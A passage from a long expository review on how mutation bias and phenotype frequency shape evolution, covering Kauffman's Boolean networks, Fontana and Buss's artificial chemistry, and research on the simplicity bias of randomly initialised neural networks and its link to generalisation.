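How often populations get stuck depends on how many separate fitness peaks there are. Srivastava and colleagues report that, without neutral mutations, a landscape can have multiple peaks only if it contains at least one pair of mutations in which each determines whether the other is helpful or harmful. But a large landscape can have a single peak even if nearly every pair of mutations interacts this way. The two-peak contests show what happens when a trap exists, but researchers cannot tell how common traps are just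 by counting these interactions.

### The dispute over mutation bias

Well before these simulations, biologists had argued about whether mutation can steer adaptation. The traditional view was that it cannot, because mutation rates are tiny compared with the effects of selection. If selection favours one variant by 1%, mutations toward another at a rate of one in a million can hardly slow the spread of the favoured variant.

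Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, showed that this argument assumes both variants are already present. In that case, mutation only shifts their proportions, and selection easily overpowers it. But mutation also introduces new variants, and a variant that arises more often has more chances to take over first. Their model has three genotypes and gives the same odds as the formula for A and B. *Constructive neutral evolution* concludes, contrary to the traditional view, that bias has this influence because new variants arrive slowly, not because mutation rates are high.

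Svensson and Berger (2019), in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*, found little support for mutation bias as an independent force in adaptation. They accept that it can interact with selection in small populations with little genetic variation, but consider this entirely consistent with standard theory. They also point out that selection can shape how mutations affect phenotypes, so a tendency to produce useful variants might look like mutation directing adaptation when it is a product of past selection. Stoltzfus (2019), in *Reactionary fringe meets mutation-biased adaptation. 1. The empirical case*, replied that they had misrepresented his side's position that mutation and selection jointly determine the outcome.

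This disagreement is partly about words. In the example of A and B, either phenotype spreads because of selection, and bias affects only which one does. One can accept this without calling bias an independent force. But "small populations" is a misleading description of the conditions, since A nearly always wins even in a population of a million if B is rare enough. Svensson and Berger's point about past selection is stronger for developing organisms than for RNA, whose folding rules follow from chemistry.

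The word "bias" has also drawn criticism from Salazar-Ciudad, who argues that development produces what it produces, and that biologists should not be surprised when forms they have only imagined fail to appear. Dingle and colleagues discuss this objection but keep the word because they use it only for measurable differences in phenotype frequency, which imply no fault in development.

How much bias matters depends partly on how often adaptation has to wait for new mutations. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* contrasts two views of adaptation. In the older one, a population already has a large stock of genetic differences, and adaptation changes their proportions. In the other, which became influential when biologists began to compare protein sequences, adaptation proceeds through individual new mutations, which selection either spreads or eliminates. Bias matters much more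 in the second view. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* likewise concludes that bias can be decisive when the first helpful mutation takes over before a rival appears.

### Evidence from real mutations

One way to find out is to look at past adaptations. Mutations that replace one DNA base with another come in two kinds. Transitions swap A with G or C with T, and transversions are all other swaps. Each base has one possible transition and two possible transversions, so a third of these mutations would be transitions if all changes were equally likely. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about 54% are transitions, which makes each transition a little over twice as likely as each transversion.

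*Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2017) collected protein changes that were probably adaptive and had occurred more than once, in nature or in the laboratory. Transitions were much more common among them than they would be if mutation bias had no effect. The result was similar for changes that had occurred more than twice. This is good evidence that adaptation tends to use the mutations that arise most often, although the excess alone does not rule out that transitions are more often beneficial. The bias is also tiny compared with the differences in φ between RNA structures, so these data do not show that arising more often can overcome a large difference in fitness.

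In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) changed the bias itself by engineering *E. coli* strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that mostly produced the normally rare kinds of mutation had access to a broader set of beneficial mutations. Exaggerating the natural bias reduced the supply of beneficial mutations up to tenfold.

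The likely reason is that evolution had already used up many of the improvements that common mutations offer. This confirms that bias affects which improvements are available, but it also suggests a limit on the arrival of the frequent. A population that has spent a long time in one environment may have already produced all the common phenotypes, so any remaining improvements would be rare phenotypes.

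Most of these studies concern mutation rates, whereas phenotype bias comes from the number of genotypes. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* treats the two together. A gene may contribute more adaptive mutations because more of its possible mutations have the required effect, which makes it a larger target. An adaptive phenotype that one mutation produces at a high rate can be as likely to appear first as one that many mutations each produce at a low rate.

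A direct test needs a common mutation and a rarer one that is demonstrably fitter. Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023), in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, found such a case in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They used two strains that had lost the ability to swim and could regain it through any of several mutations. Only one strain had a hotspot, a site that mutates unusually often. Six silent DNA changes, which leave the protein the same, created the hotspot.

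On soft agar, where bacteria that can swim reach fresh nutrients, the strain with the hotspot regained the ability to swim within two to six days, almost always through the same single-base change. The strain without it took three to 13 days and used many different mutations. In a nutrient-poor medium, 13 of the 16 swimmers that had evolved there without the hotspot were faster than the common hotspot mutant. In a rich medium, most of the alternatives were no better or were worse, so most alternatives outperformed the common mutant only in the poor medium.

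Flanagan and colleagues then put equal numbers of non-swimming bacteria from both strains on the same plates. In the poor medium, the hotspot strain alone led the advance on five of six plates, and on the sixth both strains began to swim at the same time. But the fastest swimmer that had evolved without the hotspot consistently beat the hotspot mutant when the two were released together in the same medium. The hotspot mutant's success in the first competition therefore depended on appearing first.

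## How does this differ from earlier claims that order arises without selection?

Some earlier biologists argued that many forms exist because growth or chemistry readily produces them, whether or not selection favours them. Their argument has much in common with the current one from phenotype frequency, but they usually had no way to calculate how likely a particular form was.

### Form and development

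The Scottish biologist D'Arcy Thompson discussed the spirals in which leaves grow around a stem. In one pattern, the spiral circles the stem three times and passes five leaves before a leaf sits exactly above an earlier one. Three and five are neighbours in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Other plants follow other neighbouring pairs. Chauncey Wright, an early supporter of Darwin, thought these arrangements were an adaptation to sunlight. The ratios of these pairs approach an angle of about 137.5 degrees between successive leaves, at which no leaf would ever sit exactly above another and shade it.

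*Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson, 1994) recounts Thompson's objections that infinitely many other angles would avoid overlap equally well, and that the ratios closest to 137.5 degrees are much rarer in plants than low ones such as 3/5, which allow frequent overlaps. In 1977, Mitchison offered an explanation that does not involve sunlight. If the stem tip and existing leaves release a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby, and each new leaf forms at the first spot where the concentration is low enough, Fibonacci spirals follow. Many other mechanisms that keep young leaves apart also produce these spirals. In this respect the spirals resemble a phenotype with a large neutral set, though Mitchison compared mechanisms rather than genotypes.

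In 1982, Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to distinguish the effects of selection from those of development. Animals plotted by their measurements form clusters with empty space between them, either because selection has eliminated the forms in the gaps or because development cannot produce them. Alberch imagined breeding one cluster for many generations with mutagens and almost no selection, while recording even the malformed embryos that die. If selection made the gaps, the descendants should fill them. If development made them, most of the old clusters should reappear, along with a few new ones that selection normally removes. Alberch expected something close to the second result. Malformed animals are useful evidence because selection acts against them, so any regularity in their forms probably comes from development.

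Structuralists such as Brian Goodwin sought to explain an organism's form mainly by the processes that generate it. According to Amundson, the most radical of them believed that little of standard evolutionary theory was worth saving. In a comment published with the biologist Stuart Kauffman's *Chapter 20 "Order for Free"* (1996), Goodwin wrote that he and Kauffman were working on the same problem, the emergence of order and novelty in evolution, but with very different approaches.

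### A soup of random programs

Fontana and Buss (1994) took the title of *The Arrival of the Fittest* from de Vries's remark. They objected that population genetics assumes that genes, individuals and populations exist, and so cannot explain where these came from. They looked for an answer in an artificial chemistry whose molecules are expressions in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which every expression can act as a function on any other.

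Their simulation starts with a collection of 1,000 random expressions. At each step, the computer picks two, applies the first to the second and simplifies the result. It adds the simplified expression to the collection and removes a random one to keep the total at 1,000. If the simplification does not finish within a set limit, the collection stays the same.

Expressions that copy others, or themselves, usually take over. The simplest is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. In *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) note that this function is very likely to turn up in a random sample, much as short programs are in random typing. When Fontana and Buss prohibited copying, they got groups of expressions that kept producing one another. These groups survived the addition of random expressions, and some pairs of groups could combine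 into a larger stable system.

Fontana and Buss emphasise that this happened "without appeal to natural selection", since the groups maintain themselves but do not reproduce. That description fits the groups, but it fits the copiers less well, because they win by multiplying faster than their rivals. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) adds that each new level of organisation appeared only after outside intervention, such as the ban on copying. Szathmáry (1995), in *A classification of replicators and lambda-calculus models of biological organization*, called the idea very promising but suggested improvements to the formulation.

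Fontana and Buss also acknowledged that they could not define which organisations are possible, or how likely each route to them would be in real chemistry. Mathis and colleagues began to address part of this by running the original code many more times. They found that complex organisations emerged more often than expected but were hard to combine. They also compared two ways of generating the initial expressions, because "random" has no single meaning for programs.

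### Kauffman's light bulbs

Kauffman asked a similar question about genes. In Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), he recalls wondering whether the gene networks that development needs were hard for evolution to find, or whether huge classes of networks are orderly anyway. He invented random Boolean networks to find out.

Such a network has N switches, each on or off, and each receives inputs from K randomly chosen switches. A random rule assigns each switch an output for every combination of its inputs, and all the switches update together. Because the number of states is finite and each state has only one successor, the network eventually enters a repeating cycle. Kauffman interpreted each cycle as a cell type, since cells with the same genes can have different stable patterns of gene activity.

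For example, suppose that two switches copy each other. If both are on or both are off, nothing changes. If only one is on, they keep swapping states. This network has three cycles, and a random starting state leads to them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. *Permutation order governs basin entropy in critical one-input Boolean networks* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example with a third switch attached, which leaves the probabilities the same. A cycle's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. The basin's share of all states corresponds to a phenotype's frequency, with starting states in place of genotypes.

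Whether a network is orderly depends on how a small disturbance spreads. Suppose each entry in a switch's rule is "on" with probability p. Flipping one input makes the switch use a different entry, which gives a different output with probability 2p(1 − p). Since each switch feeds K others on average, one flipped switch changes about 2Kp(1 − p) switches at the next step. The boundary between order and chaos lies where this number equals 1, the condition that *An open problem* (2024) gives for very large networks.

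With p = 1/2, the average is K/2, so the boundary is at K = 2. Disturbances die out when K is 1. When K is 3, flipping one switch changes about 58 switches after ten steps in a large network. If 90% of the entries are "on", the boundary moves to about K = 5.6. Neural networks with random weights can also be ordered or chaotic.

Kauffman's 1969 paper *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* reported that networks with two or three inputs per gene behave with great order, although later theory classes those with three inputs as chaotic. He called this "order for free". In Edge's *Chapter 20 "Order for Free"*, he argues that selection may never have got started without some existing order, because it needs reasonably reliable variants to act on.

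### How many cycles?

Kauffman also made a numerical prediction. In simulations with K = 2, the number of cycles seemed to grow as the square root of N. He wrote in *The Origins of Order*, as quoted by Leitl (1997) in *SCI:BIO*, that the number of cell types grows in about the same way with the number of genes, from three in yeast to about 250 in humans. Biologists then thought that humans had around 100,000 genes, which would give about 316 cell types. The current estimate of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes would give about 140.

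The square-root law was an artefact of sampling. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, proved that for K = 2 the average number of cycles grows faster than any power of N. The number of cycles of length 2 grows as N^(1/3), of length 4 as N, and of length 7 as N³. Longer cycles have still higher exponents, so no fixed power of N can bound the total.

The early simulations tried at most 200 starting states per network. When Samuelsson and Troein tried 100, they also got the square-root law, but they kept finding more cycles as they increased the number of starting states. Most cycles have basins so small that a random start almost never leads to them. Sampling random genotypes misses rare phenotypes for the same reason.

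In *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, Fink and Sheldon (2023) found the exact growth rate of the number of cycles for a simpler case. Each switch has one input and either copies or inverts it, so a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks on average. Only the switches that form closed loops affect the number of cycles, and m of them allow at most 2ᵐ cycles. Averaged over all networks, the number of cycles grows as (2/√e)ᴺ, or about 1.213ᴺ.

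For 1,000 switches, the mean is around 10⁸⁴ cycles. But an average network of this size has only about 40 switches in loops, which allow at most 2⁴⁰ cycles, or about a trillion. The mean is so much larger because it includes extremely rare networks with about half of their switches in loops. Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) show in *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one* that rare networks also dominate the mean cycle length, so it does not describe a typical network.

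Fink and Sheldon expect exponential growth for K = 2 as well, but nobody has proved it. At least in the one-input case, the square-root law fails even if we discount cycles with tiny basins, which cells would seldom reach. Liu and colleagues calculated the average uncertainty about which cycle a random start will reach. To leading order, it equals the uncertainty among 2^(1.25√N) equally likely cycles, a number that also grows faster than any power of N.

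The broader claim has held up better. According to Bavisetty and colleagues, when networks at the boundary have more than one input per switch, almost all switches eventually stop changing, so sparse random networks can be orderly without selection. It is less certain how far this applies to cells. Physics Today's *hip bone is connected to ii* calls the idea that biological networks operate near the boundary rough but reasonable, yet reports that the well-studied ones do not look like randomly drawn networks.

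### Why many biologists were unconvinced

*From developmental constraint to evolvability* describes constraint as one of the main ideas biologists used in the 1980s to try to show that development mattered to evolution. In 1985, John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on their variability, caused by the developmental system. This became the standard definition. They also catalogued kinds of constraint, not all of them developmental, and gave guidelines for classifying them. Their definition covers everything from a slight bias to a complete impossibility, so knowing that something is a constraint is not enough to know how much it matters.

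Claims about constraint were also hard to test. A gap between clusters of animals fits either of Alberch's explanations, and nobody can suspend selection in nature for many generations. Showing that a constraint has held back adaptation is harder still, because it requires knowing the fitness of a form that does not exist. Amundson's example is that land vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and there is no animal on which to test whether two would have been better.

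A further objection was that constraints do not explain function. Mitchison's model explains why leaves form spirals, but not why leaves are good at catching light. In 1988, Niklas simulated several spiral patterns and found that they caught different amounts of light, but plants could make up the difference by changing the spacing or tilt of their leaves. Some defenders of adaptation concluded that constraints only set the limits within which selection finds the best design, a view they had always accepted.

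Amundson replies that this misses the point, because developmental biologists want to explain form, and a limit on form exists even if it does the organism no harm. This is a good defence of studying constraints, but on this view function still needs a separate explanation.

### What frequencies add

Measuring phenotype frequency replaces the vague idea of a constraint with a probability for each form. Dingle and colleagues report that the frequencies of RNA structures differ by ten orders of magnitude for sequences of 20 bases and by an estimated 50 orders of magnitude for sequences of 100 bases. This makes the rarest structures effectively impossible to find, even though no rule forbids them. The probabilities also provide a null model, which researchers have compared with natural RNA. Alberch's experiment also becomes possible, at least on a computer. Malone and colleagues in effect carried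 it out with their simulated leaves, most of which became unlobed.

The other advance is an account of how the bias interacts with selection. Kauffman never denied that selection matters, but in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* he could say only that it mingles with self-organisation "in barely understood ways". For RNA, the probability that a mutation turns phenotype q into phenotype p is roughly

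φ ≈ (1 − ρ) × f,

where ρ is the share of mutations that leave q unchanged and f is the frequency of p. If half of all mutations are neutral and f is one in a million, about one mutation in two million produces p. Combined with the population size, the mutation rate and the fitness of each phenotype, this gives an estimate of whether p will appear before a rival takes over.

It also suggests a better answer to the objection about function. Dingle and colleagues attribute the hammerhead ribozyme's ability to cut itself to selection, and only its structure to phenotype bias. This answer still depends on other structures being able to cut themselves about as well, which is as hard to establish as the advantages of a second limb bone.

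Dingle and colleagues consider phenotype bias close in spirit to structuralism because it comes from the genotype-phenotype map itself. They contrast it with the five digits of vertebrate limbs, which may be a historical accident that development later made hard to change. If evolution started again, limbs might have a different number of digits, but RNA would probably take much the same shapes. Laboratory experiments that repeatedly evolve RNA from random sequences can partly test this prediction.

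### What counts as one form?

A phenotype's frequency depends on which genotypes the researcher groups together. In the four-digit map, the phenotype 11 is twice as frequent as 011 and four times as frequent as 0011 or 1011. But if the researcher treats 011, 0011 and 1011 as variants of a single form, that form has a frequency of 25%, the same as 11, and the bias between them disappears without any change to the genotypes.

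The older debate had the same problem. Niklas concluded that leaf spirals were not strictly a constraint, because plants could compensate for a poor pattern. Amundson points out that this conclusion holds only if the trait includes leaf spacing and tilt as well as the spiral, since the spiral alone is clearly constrained. Niklas had in effect defined the trait by what the plant needs to catch light.

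For RNA, researchers can check whether the level of detail matters by repeating the analysis at several levels, and Dingle and colleagues got similar results at all five they tried. Leaves and limbs have no such standard set of levels. A biologist who calls every undivided leaf "unlobed" puts a long grass blade and a round water-lily pad in the same category, which will be more frequent than either shape alone.

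## Are neural networks biased toward simple functions before training?

A network with random weights has not learned anything, so any pattern in the functions such networks compute comes from the parameter-function map. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their small network with seven binary inputs, much as other researchers studied RNA by folding random sequences.

### Ten billion random networks

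They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights. For each set, they ran the network on all 128 input patterns in a fixed order and recorded its outputs as a string of 128 binary digits, which identifies the function. For example, "always 0" gives 128 zeros, and "copy the last input" gives 010101… They then counted how often each string appeared.

Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws. If all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common and found that the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, about 1% of random networks compute the most common function and about 0.01% compute the hundredth. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

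Extrapolating the formula to the last rank gives probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. At most about ten of these orders of magnitude were observed, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

In a sample of 100 million networks, every high-probability function was also simple, with a low Lempel–Ziv complexity, as the complexity bound predicts. Probability correlated with the size of the shortest Boolean expression for the function too, so the result does not depend on the compression method. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar correlation in a larger image-recognition network, using its labels for 1,000 photographs from the standard data set CIFAR-10. They had to approximate the probabilities for this network because no labelling of 1,000 images would come up twice.

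### A proof for one neuron

The complexity bound does not show that a map is biased. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that the bias exists for a single neuron without the constant term b. The proof assumes only that each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs and w₁ is larger in magnitude than w₂. The four combinations of weight signs are equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s among the neuron's four outputs.

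| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Inputs that give 1 | Number of 1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

Each number of 1s from 0 to 3 therefore has a probability of 1/4. The probabilities are also equal with more inputs, so with seven inputs, each number of 1s from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has no 1s, so "always 0" has a probability of 1/128. Seven of the functions that a neuron can compute have a single 1, so their probabilities average 1/896. Far more functions have around 64 1s, so each has a much smaller probability on average.

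This resembles Fink's result for layered machines, except that the neuron is also more likely to produce some functions than others with the same number of 1s. Among functions with 64 1s, the seven most common each copy one of the inputs.

Most modern networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The same study proves that, in very wide networks without constant terms, adding ReLU layers never weakens the average bias toward functions that nearly always give the same answer. With enough layers, the two functions that always give the same answer have almost all of the probability.

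The one exception is a single neuron without a constant term whose inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its answers are 1s and it cannot be biased toward functions with few or many 1s. The bias returns after a few layers are added.

### Weakening the bias

These results do not show that the bias helps networks generalise, since some other property of the networks might explain why they do. To test this, Mingard and colleagues needed to change the bias while keeping the architecture the same. The bias of ReLU networks hardly depends on the size of the weights, so the researchers used tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

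Like Kauffman's networks of switches, tanh networks can be ordered or chaotic. When the initial weights are small, different inputs produce increasingly similar activity from one layer to the next, and when the weights are large, even similar inputs produce increasingly different activity. In an earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) worked out the extreme case of an infinitely wide and deep network with very large weights. Its outputs for different inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every function is equally likely and the bias disappears.

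The main experiment used networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh neurons. The spread of the initial weights, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior over functions closely resembled that of a ReLU network, and it became less biased as σ_w increased. Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns until the networks made no errors on them, and tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

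On simple targets, networks initialized with σ_w = 8 made many more errors on the test patterns than those with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training patterns did no better than guessing on any target.

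### Why a weaker bias is not enough

The σ_w = 8 network is still strongly biased. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so a given one of these simple functions would appear about once in roughly 30 trillion random networks.

Each complex function is unlikely, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20. If the probability of each function halves with every extra bit, these two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. If the probability falls by a factor of only 2^0.9 per bit, the network is 256 times as likely to compute a function with a complexity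 of 100 bits as one with 20.

At σ_w = 1, the effects nearly cancelled, and random networks computed functions spread almost evenly over the range of complexities. At σ_w = 8, nearly all computed complex functions. A modest weakening of the bias can therefore greatly change what a typical network computes.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every trained network whose function was more complex than a chosen limit. All the methods generalised best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. As the limit rose above that level, choosing at random among the functions that fit the training data gave steadily more errors. The σ_w = 1 networks were hardly affected, because training rarely produced the more complex functions.

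### Predicting the trained network

If the prior matters, one should be able to combine it with the training data to predict which functions trained networks compute. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f after seeing a training set S:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S).

P(f) is the prior. P(S|f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the probability that a random network fits all the examples. The data therefore rule out the functions that do not fit them, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of the rest.

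There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting them all. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target. They then multiplied the average by the prior probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity.

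The predictions closely matched the complexities of the trained networks for three targets, several sizes of training set and both values of σ_w. The results changed little when the predictions used the closest 50 functions instead of the single closest one. This match is the best evidence in the study that the prior matters, because the predictions account for the difference between the two kinds of network without using any information about training. Large initial weights might also have harmed generalisation by disrupting training, but that is not needed to explain the difference. However, the predictions concern only the complexity of the learned functions, not whether gradient descent finds individual functions as often as the prior predicts.

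For realistic tasks, P(S) is easier to estimate than the probability of each function. Valle Pérez and colleagues used P(S) to calculate upper limits on the error, assuming that training is roughly equally likely to reach any setting of the weights that fits the data. They trained networks on 10,000 images to sort ten classes into two groups of five. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an image-recognition network had an error of 2.3%, and the upper limit was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%. The limits are loose, but they were higher for harder data sets and rose as the researchers replaced more labels with random ones.

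The MNIST limit implies that a random network would label all 10,000 training images correctly with a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁴⁰⁰, compared with about e⁻⁶⁹⁰⁰ for coin flips. Before training, the network is therefore far more likely to produce the correct labels than to produce a typical random labelling.

Mingard and colleagues also varied σ_w in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As before, larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors, and random networks computed more complex functions. These networks were too large for the full Bayesian prediction, so these results are consistent with the explanation but are a weaker test of it.

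### What the reviewers doubted

Nature Communications published the anonymous reviews of the 2025 study and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer called the main experiment "extremely unrealistic" and argued that the title should mention only small networks with seven Boolean inputs. In reply, Mingard and colleagues compared their network to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnetism that still reproduces its essential behaviour. They argued that the puzzle is fully present in the small network, because it can easily learn functions that fit the examples but generalise badly.

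This did not persuade the reviewer, so the researchers added a test with 128 inputs. An ordinary network generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger σ_w generalised on neither. The larger test answers the concern about seven inputs well, but it leaves open whether the result applies to other architectures and to data such as text.

A reviewer raised a more technical objection, which was that existing theory might already explain why large networks generalise. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Researchers can calculate a kernel method's error on a given task, and the error is low when the task matches the patterns the method learns most easily. Mingard and colleagues replied that these calculations measure how well a method suits a task but don't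 explain why it does. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication.

In tanh networks of infinite depth, the transition to chaos occurs at σ_w = 1. With ten layers the change is gradual, and the spread of complexities starts to shift noticeably at about σ_w = 1.5. The σ_w = 8 networks are therefore far into the chaotic range, and Mingard and colleagues call them artificial. They are useful for testing the explanation, but engineers would not normally train a network that starts this way.

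### Which networks have the bias?

The bias is hard to remove in ReLU networks but depends on the weights in tanh networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this dependence across many network designs in *Neural Redshift*. They gave each random network two continuous inputs, recorded its output at every point on a grid, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured how quickly the brightness varied across the image, how well it compressed, and what degree of polynomial was needed to describe it. The three measures agreed closely.

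| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
| --- | --- |
| Using ReLU or similar neurons | lower |
| Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer to a standard range | removes the effect of weight size |
| Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged | much lower |
| Making layers wider | none |
| Making weights larger or adding layers | little or none with ReLU; much higher with tanh or sine neurons |
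| Multiplying internal signals together | higher, even with ReLU |

ReLU networks are insensitive to the size of the weights because multiplying a ReLU's weights by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing the shape of the function. In a tanh neuron, the same change turns a gentle slope into a sharp step, and several layers of sharp steps can produce a very irregular function.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slow or fast variation. Its output looked like noise when its weights were random, and it was practically useless after training. They conclude that the bias toward simplicity comes from common components and is not inherent to neural networks. Engineers may have kept these components partly because they produce a useful bias, although the usual explanation is that they make training more stable. Designs biased toward complexity can do better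 on some tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders.

Almost all the random ReLU networks in these experiments computed simple functions, whereas Mingard and colleagues' networks ranged across all levels of complexity. The inputs probably explain much of this difference. Neighbouring points on a fine grid are almost identical, so a smooth function gives them nearly the same output. Two different Boolean inputs differ by at least one whole digit, so the output can change more between them.

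### Transformers

Current language models are transformers. Their residual connections and layer normalisation bias them toward simple functions, but their attention layers bias them toward complex ones by multiplying internal signals together. One therefore has to measure the overall effect. Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce low-complexity sequences, and that changing the architecture changes their complexity. They also cite an earlier finding by Goldblum and colleagues that language models are biased toward low-complexity sequences even before training.

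So transformers probably start with some bias toward simplicity. It is much less certain how far that bias explains what a large language model learns. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which training introduces. Their theory addresses only why large networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from why some generalise better than others.

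### What counts as simple?

Researchers have used "simple" to mean that a function has a short program, varies slowly, or has low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input rarely changes the answer. These measures largely agree on small Boolean tasks. In the 2023 version of their study, Mingard and colleagues report that Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity also correlates with other measures of complexity in transformers. But Mingard and colleagues knew of no comparison of the measures on popular image data sets.

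The parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its input digits are 1, has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any one digit changes the output. In one of the 2023 tests, a network trained on parity could do worse than guessing on new inputs. This is probably because it tended to give similar inputs the same output, which is wrong for parity whenever they differ in one digit. A bias toward low sensitivity is therefore only partly a bias toward short programs.

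The choice of measure also affects which parts of a network seem to matter. In the 2019 proof and experiments, a wider spread of constant terms strengthened the bias toward functions with few or many 1s. But Teney and colleagues found that the size of these terms did not affect how quickly a function varies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, point out that there is still no generally accepted measure of simplicity that works for large trained networks. They propose gradually changing one data point into another and fitting a polynomial to the network's output along the way. If the output changes almost in a straight line, the polynomial needs only low powers and the function counts as simple.

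Across 27 training configurations of an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, networks that were simpler by this measure had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The measure tracked the gap better than the overall size of the weights or how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. This supports a link between simplicity and generalisation in more realistic networks but does not show that the simplicity was present before training.

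### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This usually helps them generalise. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved a result that may help explain why.

The theorem concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can store an unlimited amount of intermediate work. Given enough steps, they can carry out any computation. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and cannot exceed a fixed size. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the theorem states that

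smallest possible weight norm ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The norm here is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each measured in units of δ and raised to a chosen power p. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the only allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, the norm is the number of nonzero weights. A function whose shortest program is 2²⁰ (about a million) bits long would then need roughly 2²⁰/20, or 52,000, nonzero weights.

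The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

1. To turn a network into a program, one lists its nonzero weights and their positions. Each value takes only a few bits, but specifying a position among n possibilities takes log₂ n bits. A network with few nonzero weights therefore has a short description.
2. To turn a program into a network, one stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large matrix. A small additional circuit reads the pattern and runs the program. Because each nonzero weight could be in many positions, it stores about log₂ K(f) bits.

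The theorem implies that if training found the best possible balance between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, the result would be close to the shortest description of the data. This holds only for very complex tasks and with the right strength of weight decay. Musat does not show that training finds this balance. Gradient descent could stop at a network with much larger weights, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that happens.

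Judging a trained network's simplicity by the size of its weights is also risky. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks with larger weights tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, because a trained network may have much larger weights than its function requires.

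The theorem also does not show that random weights tend to give simple functions. It identifies the network with the smallest norm for each function, while the prior depends on the size of the region of weight space that gives that function, which is the counterpart of a neutral set. Musat looked for a connection between the two by drawing the weights of ever wider looped networks independently at random. Networks with small norms almost never appeared if the expected number of nonzero weights grew without limit, and almost none of the networks produced any output if it stayed finite. Networks with many nonzero weights may still favour short programs, but nobody has shown this.

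## Does gradient descent find what random sampling of weights would find?

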